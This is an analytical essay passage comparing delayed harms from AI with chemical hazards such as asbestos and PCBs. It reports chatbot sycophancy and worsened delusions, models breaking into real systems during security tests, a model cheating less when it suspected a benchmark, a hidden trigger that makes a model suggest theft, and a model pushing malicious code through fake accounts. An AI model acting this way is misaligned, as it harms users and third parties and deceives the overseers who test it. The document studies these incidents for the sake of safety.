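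Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes. People in a first episode may be more vulnerable. The illness could also come before the chatbot use, since people in the early stages of psychosis often search online for an explanation of what they are experiencing, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

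*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports much larger figures for signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed, according to Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
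|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first two rows include people who may be ill or in danger for any reason, and many would have been so without ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that small detection errors matter when a sign is this rare. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users as psychotic or manic, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000.

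In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users revealed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The study included only cases of reported harm and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how common such conversations are or whether the chatbots caused the harm.

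News media have also covered the suicides of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.ai, and Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. In November 2025 campaigners filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of delusions and suicide. OpenAI says an update that autumn cut undesirable responses in conversations involving such problems by 65 to 80%, by its own measure. The company already tested how new models respond to suicidal users, and it then added tests for emotional reliance and for non-suicidal mental health emergencies.

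### Break-ins that people had reason to expect

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI reported its case on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July, and the company later found a fourth incident from January.

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises where a model had to break into a practice target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, also attributes the incidents to the models' behavior. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued the task even when this could do harm. One model did stop once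 it concluded that its environment was real.

Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in reports on earlier models, and it does not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, which would have prevented the break-ins. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this serious, because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs of whether the situation was real or simulated. The company has since added such a test. In a simulated repeat, the worst of the models took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

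### The four dates

The table applies the four-date test. For the break-ins, the first column gives the earliest known incident.

| Effect | Wide use | First stated | Good evidence | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | by 2023, for fine-tuning | February 2025 | June 2025 | Partial |
| Subliminal learning | by 2023, for fine-tuning | July 2025 | July 2025, in some models | None known |
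| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Before the launch | 27 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 |
| Worsened delusions | November 2022 | 2023 | 2026 for a link, cause unproven | Partial, from 2025 |
| Break-ins during tests | January 2026 | Before 2026 | July 2026 | Partial, from August 2026 |

All of these intervals are shorter than the five-year limits used for the older cases, so those limits can't distinguish between them. A simpler test is whether anyone had described the effect before people observed it. By that test, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning were unconceived, and the other three were not. Østergaard's warning came less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, but OpenAI did not announce routine tests for signs of psychosis and mania until October 2025.

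Most of the intervals are only months long, and OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within four days of releasing it. But even an effect that appears quickly can go unnoticed. Anthropic had complete records of the January break-in but did not find it until August, after its first search missed it.

Some remedies may also hide an effect instead of removing it. Evans's group trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they included fish or seafood, in which case they also contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A safety test would miss this behavior unless it mentioned the sea.

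Chatbots have been in wide use for only four years, so any harm from them that takes longer to develop has not yet appeared. The Vanderbilt records cover less than three and a half years, from December 2022 to April 2026. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on one patient, says that measuring how often chatbots harm mental health will require following whole populations over time.

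## Does ignorance about AI resemble ignorance about chemicals?

More than a billion people use AI, four years after ChatGPT opened to the public. None of the technologies in the eight older cases spread so quickly, and fast adoption makes a delayed harm worse because more people are exposed before it appears. Suppose a harm appears five years after a person starts using a product. If the number of users doubles every ten years, about 70% of them have already used it for five years, and doctors can see most of the damage. If the number doubles every year, only 3% have, and most of the damage has yet to appear. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled each year, from about 100 million in late 2023 to 800 million in October 2025.

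### Similar products and listed harms

A few companies supply most of the AI that people use, much as asbestos, CFCs and PCBs each dominated their markets. These companies also build their models in similar ways, so changing supplier may not remove a problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months.

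Companies and governments mostly test AI for harms that somebody has already listed. The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers cyber, chemistry and biology capabilities, among other subjects. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic works through threat models, which describe how a particular kind of harm could come about, and argues that this is sufficient. The company also considers misalignment that it has failed to detect, and judges a severe and pervasive form of it very unlikely. But somebody has already named undetected misalignment as a possible effect, so it falls under uncertainty, not ignorance.

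Anthropic's confidence rests partly on its experience with earlier models. Southwood's committee reasoned in the same way when it inferred from 200 years of experience with scrapie that BSE was probably harmless to people. The inference fails if the new case differs from the old one in a relevant way, and Anthropic acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

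Outsiders can't easily check such arguments, because developers hold most of the safety data. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report, and OpenAI keeps its fine-tuning method secret. Regulators similarly lack safety data on most PFAS.

Even good data from a developer may not predict what happens in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The break-ins of 2026 depended on a misconfigured test environment, and PCBs escaped from "closed" transformers through equally ordinary failures.

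### What persistence and latency would mean for AI

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update in about a day. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run the model. Published weights are the closest equivalent in AI to the persistence of PCBs, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove many of the safeguards by fine-tuning.

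The analogy between PCBs and copied model weights is not very close. PCBs in the Baltic got into seals whether or not anybody wanted them to, while copied weights do nothing until someone runs them. Most people also move on to newer models, so a harm to ordinary users would probably fade as they stopped using the model that caused it. Harm from deliberate misuse could last longer, because a criminal needs only one old copy that is good enough for the purpose.

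Even a system that can be withdrawn may be hard to remove once people depend on it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, months after the model's flattery had caused alarm. So many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can safeguard against the risks. If an electricity company has dismissed the staff who could run the grid without AI, it can switch off a faulty model only after hiring and training replacements.

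The most likely slow harms from AI are social, such as the loss of a skill that people no longer practise. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible early case from four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no randomised comparison, and other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, though, a trial that measured only how well doctors did with AI would have missed it.

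Losses in other skills would take longer to detect. A child who started school at six in 2023 will turn 18 in 2035, so an effect of using chatbots in childhood on how adults reason could stay hidden for nearly as long as the injuries from DES.

### Warnings older than the technology

People warned about AI long before anyone could build it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if we use a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

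In the older cases, no one published the decisive effect behind any of the harms before the technology came into wide use. On the four-date test, the danger of a machine with the wrong purpose has been a matter of uncertainty since 1960, so if such a machine does serious damage, its makers can't plead ignorance as the makers of CFCs could. On the same test, any delay in acting on the danger since good evidence began to appear has been neglect.

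As with asbestos, how much the early warnings cover depends on how broadly one describes the effect. Wiener's warning fits the GPT-4o update quite well, because OpenAI rewarded user approval and got a model that flattered users. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first well-known chatbot in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief contact with it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". If that counts as the first statement of the harm Østergaard described in 2023, it came 46 years before ChatGPT.

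Nothing Wiener or Good wrote would have led a researcher to expect that training a model on flawed code makes it praise Nazis, or that a liking for owls can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers. A company that took Wiener seriously might have checked a model's general behaviour after every round of training. That would have revealed the first effect, but it would have revealed the second only if the company happened to ask the model about owls. AI therefore involves ignorance as well as uncertainty, and the most familiar warnings concern only the uncertainty.

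### Records that people can search again

AI companies can keep a complete record of what a model did, whereas asbestos investigators had to reconstruct exposures from the memories of widows. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to roughly 481 million when it learned that it had missed an incident. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

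These records are far fuller than any museum's collection of eggshells. As with Ratcliffe's eggs, people can go back to them with a question nobody had thought of when they were made. But in both cases somebody has to think of the question, and Anthropic was looking for a kind of incident it already knew about. The transcripts also show what the model wrote and did, but not what happened to the user a year later. When people run published weights on their own machines, there may be no record at all.

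Finding an incident is easier than explaining it. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares AI failures with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling pipe, and later landed six of seven missions on the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies cannot analyse a failure in this way and instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

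That was a fair description of most responses in August 2025, but it is too strong as a claim about what anyone can do. OpenAI's researchers had already traced much of emergent misalignment to a pattern of activity inside the model, though they were still far from being able to identify the exact component responsible.

### Testing a system that recognises the test

A chemical would affect a rat the same way even if the rat knew it was in a toxicology study. AI models, however, increasingly recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

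The model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs of changed behaviour and judged that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says very little about whether this influence made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

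An informal experiment on a closely related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests an answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line had reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, which peralice had picked because it seemed the most informative. If the result holds more widely, a tester who sees 7% should expect about five times as much cheating where the model does not suspect a test.

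The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company had programmed them to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, whereas nobody seems to have intended Fable to behave better in tests.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Anthropic's models did in the break-ins when they treated real systems as simulated ones. A model that treats every situation as a test may behave well in the laboratory but carelessly outside it.

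Tests have misled toxicologists too, as when mice showed no harm from thalidomide. But the difference between mice and people stayed the same while researchers looked for it, and tests on rabbits eventually revealed the danger. With AI, each new model can make earlier tests less informative, so on this point the comparison with chemicals makes AI look safer than it is. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind it, reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected when it warned of this in May.

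### Experiments, alarms and resilience

Van de Poel regards new technologies as experiments on society because some of their effects are unknown, and he wants people to run these experiments responsibly. He argues that trying to foresee every effect still leaves surprises and draws attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios. His 16 conditions for a responsible experiment include monitoring the technology, being able to stop it, expanding its use gradually, and keeping society from becoming locked into it.

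In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Van de Poel (2023) attributes unintended effects to carelessness, ignorance, or indeterminacy, where the outcome depends on things that have yet to happen. He thinks ignorance and indeterminacy are more likely with AI than with older technologies, because AI can adapt its behaviour to its surroundings. He therefore wants developers to store earlier versions of a system so that they can go back to one, though he accepts that they can't reverse everything a system has done.

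The argument fits some systems better than others. Chatbots do most of their learning before release, so much of their unpredictability in use comes from what people ask of them and from companies' updates. The remedy still works well for chatbots, and OpenAI used it on GPT-4o, but it does not help with published weights. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that somebody must be able to stop a real experiment, and by that standard an open release is not an experiment. Individuals can also find it hard to withdraw. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where employees often cannot opt out without changing jobs.

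Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that society will learn from its mistakes in time. They expect the most dangerous systems to give no clear warning, and they expect people to explain away the weaker signs. Each sign looks minor at first and is old news by the time a worse one follows. They call this the "Lemoine effect", after a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. People might draw the wrong lesson even from a disaster, since companies could respond to an AI-assisted attack by calling for better AI to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt the development of the most advanced AI now.

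The older cases support part of this. People discounted or ignored warnings about asbestos, PCBs and BSE for years. The ozone hole is the best counterexample, because governments agreed on a treaty within about two and a half years, but a decade of argument about CFCs had prepared them for the news. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to prepare for an alarm before it sounds. They call the response to earlier signs "a collective shrug", which describes 2026 less well. The break-ins that July led to published investigations and new tests within three months, though nothing close to the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want.

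Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, are more hopeful about warnings. They propose that experts list the steps towards a major development, map which steps depend on which, and watch for those that open the way to many others. They call these steps "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. The method could give the public time to debate a change before it arrives. But somebody must first choose which development to look out for, so the method helps with uncertainty but not with ignorance.

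In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on coping with harm when it comes. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning models and restricting access will not be enough. They call resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience is especially useful under ignorance because nobody has to identify the harm in advance. A hospital that can still work on paper is prepared for a software fault, a cyberattack or a model that starts giving bad advice. Wildavsky recommended resilience for the same reason.

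Like his trial and error, it fails against harms that people notice too late, and it would not have helped the children of women who took DES. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which would leave more time to notice harms. Adoption may well be slow in hospitals and other places where mistakes kill people, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025, but Pendleton and colleagues' account of critical infrastructure suggests otherwise.

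### Which lessons carry over

The European Environment Agency advises judging a technology by how long a mistake would last, and this advice applies well to AI. It is a reason to test a model more thoroughly before publishing its weights than before offering it as a service, even if nobody can say what might go wrong. It is also a reason to keep a way of working without AI wherever a failure would be serious.

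The advice to keep several technologies in use applies only partly to AI. Buying from several AI companies protects a customer if one of them fails or withdraws a product. It protects much less against faults that the companies' models share, so real diversity would have to include methods that do not use these models.

Long-term monitoring matters as much for AI as for chemicals, but it may be harder. Researchers could compare women exposed to DES in the womb with women who were not. AI has a billion users, so it will soon have affected almost everyone in rich countries, and the few people it hasn't affected will differ from everyone else in other ways too. School results, health records and samples of people's writing from before 2022 are therefore worth keeping, as the eggshells were.

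The lesson about testing in real conditions supports staged release, where a company offers a model to a small group first. OpenAI released its early model GPT-2 in four steps during 2019 for this reason. But a small trial will usually miss rare harms. In the Vanderbilt study, chatbots had worsened psychotic symptoms in about one patient in 7,700. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 such patients would have a 12% chance of including at least one case, and a trial would need about 23,000 patients to raise that chance to 95%. A trial must also measure the right thing, and OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update did not.

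Lay knowledge may be more useful with AI than it was with chemicals. The fishing families of Minamata could not test their water for mercury, but anyone with an account can experiment on a chatbot, as peralice did. However, users lack a place to report what they find. Since August 2025 the European Union has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include serious harm to a person's health, whatever the mechanism, so the rule could cover an effect that nobody expected. Under a Californian law that took effect in January 2026, both companies and members of the public can report incidents, but only from a short list that includes loss of control over a model. Someone who sees a relative's delusions getting worse usually could not report it under this law. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports of any suspected side effect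 of a medicine, would be a better example to follow.

Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. The California law protects certain employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, defined as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. An employee who warned of a danger nobody had foreseen might not be protected. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI law, but it still doesn't cover harms that no law forbids.

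The lesson about independent regulators applies to AI with little change. AISI tests some models before release, and it has shown how an outside body can report on failures, including its own. In July 2026 it found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. One of them, Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. The institute published an incident report and then, in October, an investigation of why the model had done it (AISI, 2026).

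Anthropic's missed incident is perhaps the best argument for giving outsiders access to AI companies' models and records. The company found the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering records to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. But a company usually decides which outsiders see its unreleased models and records, just as Monsanto could once decide who saw its file on PCBs.
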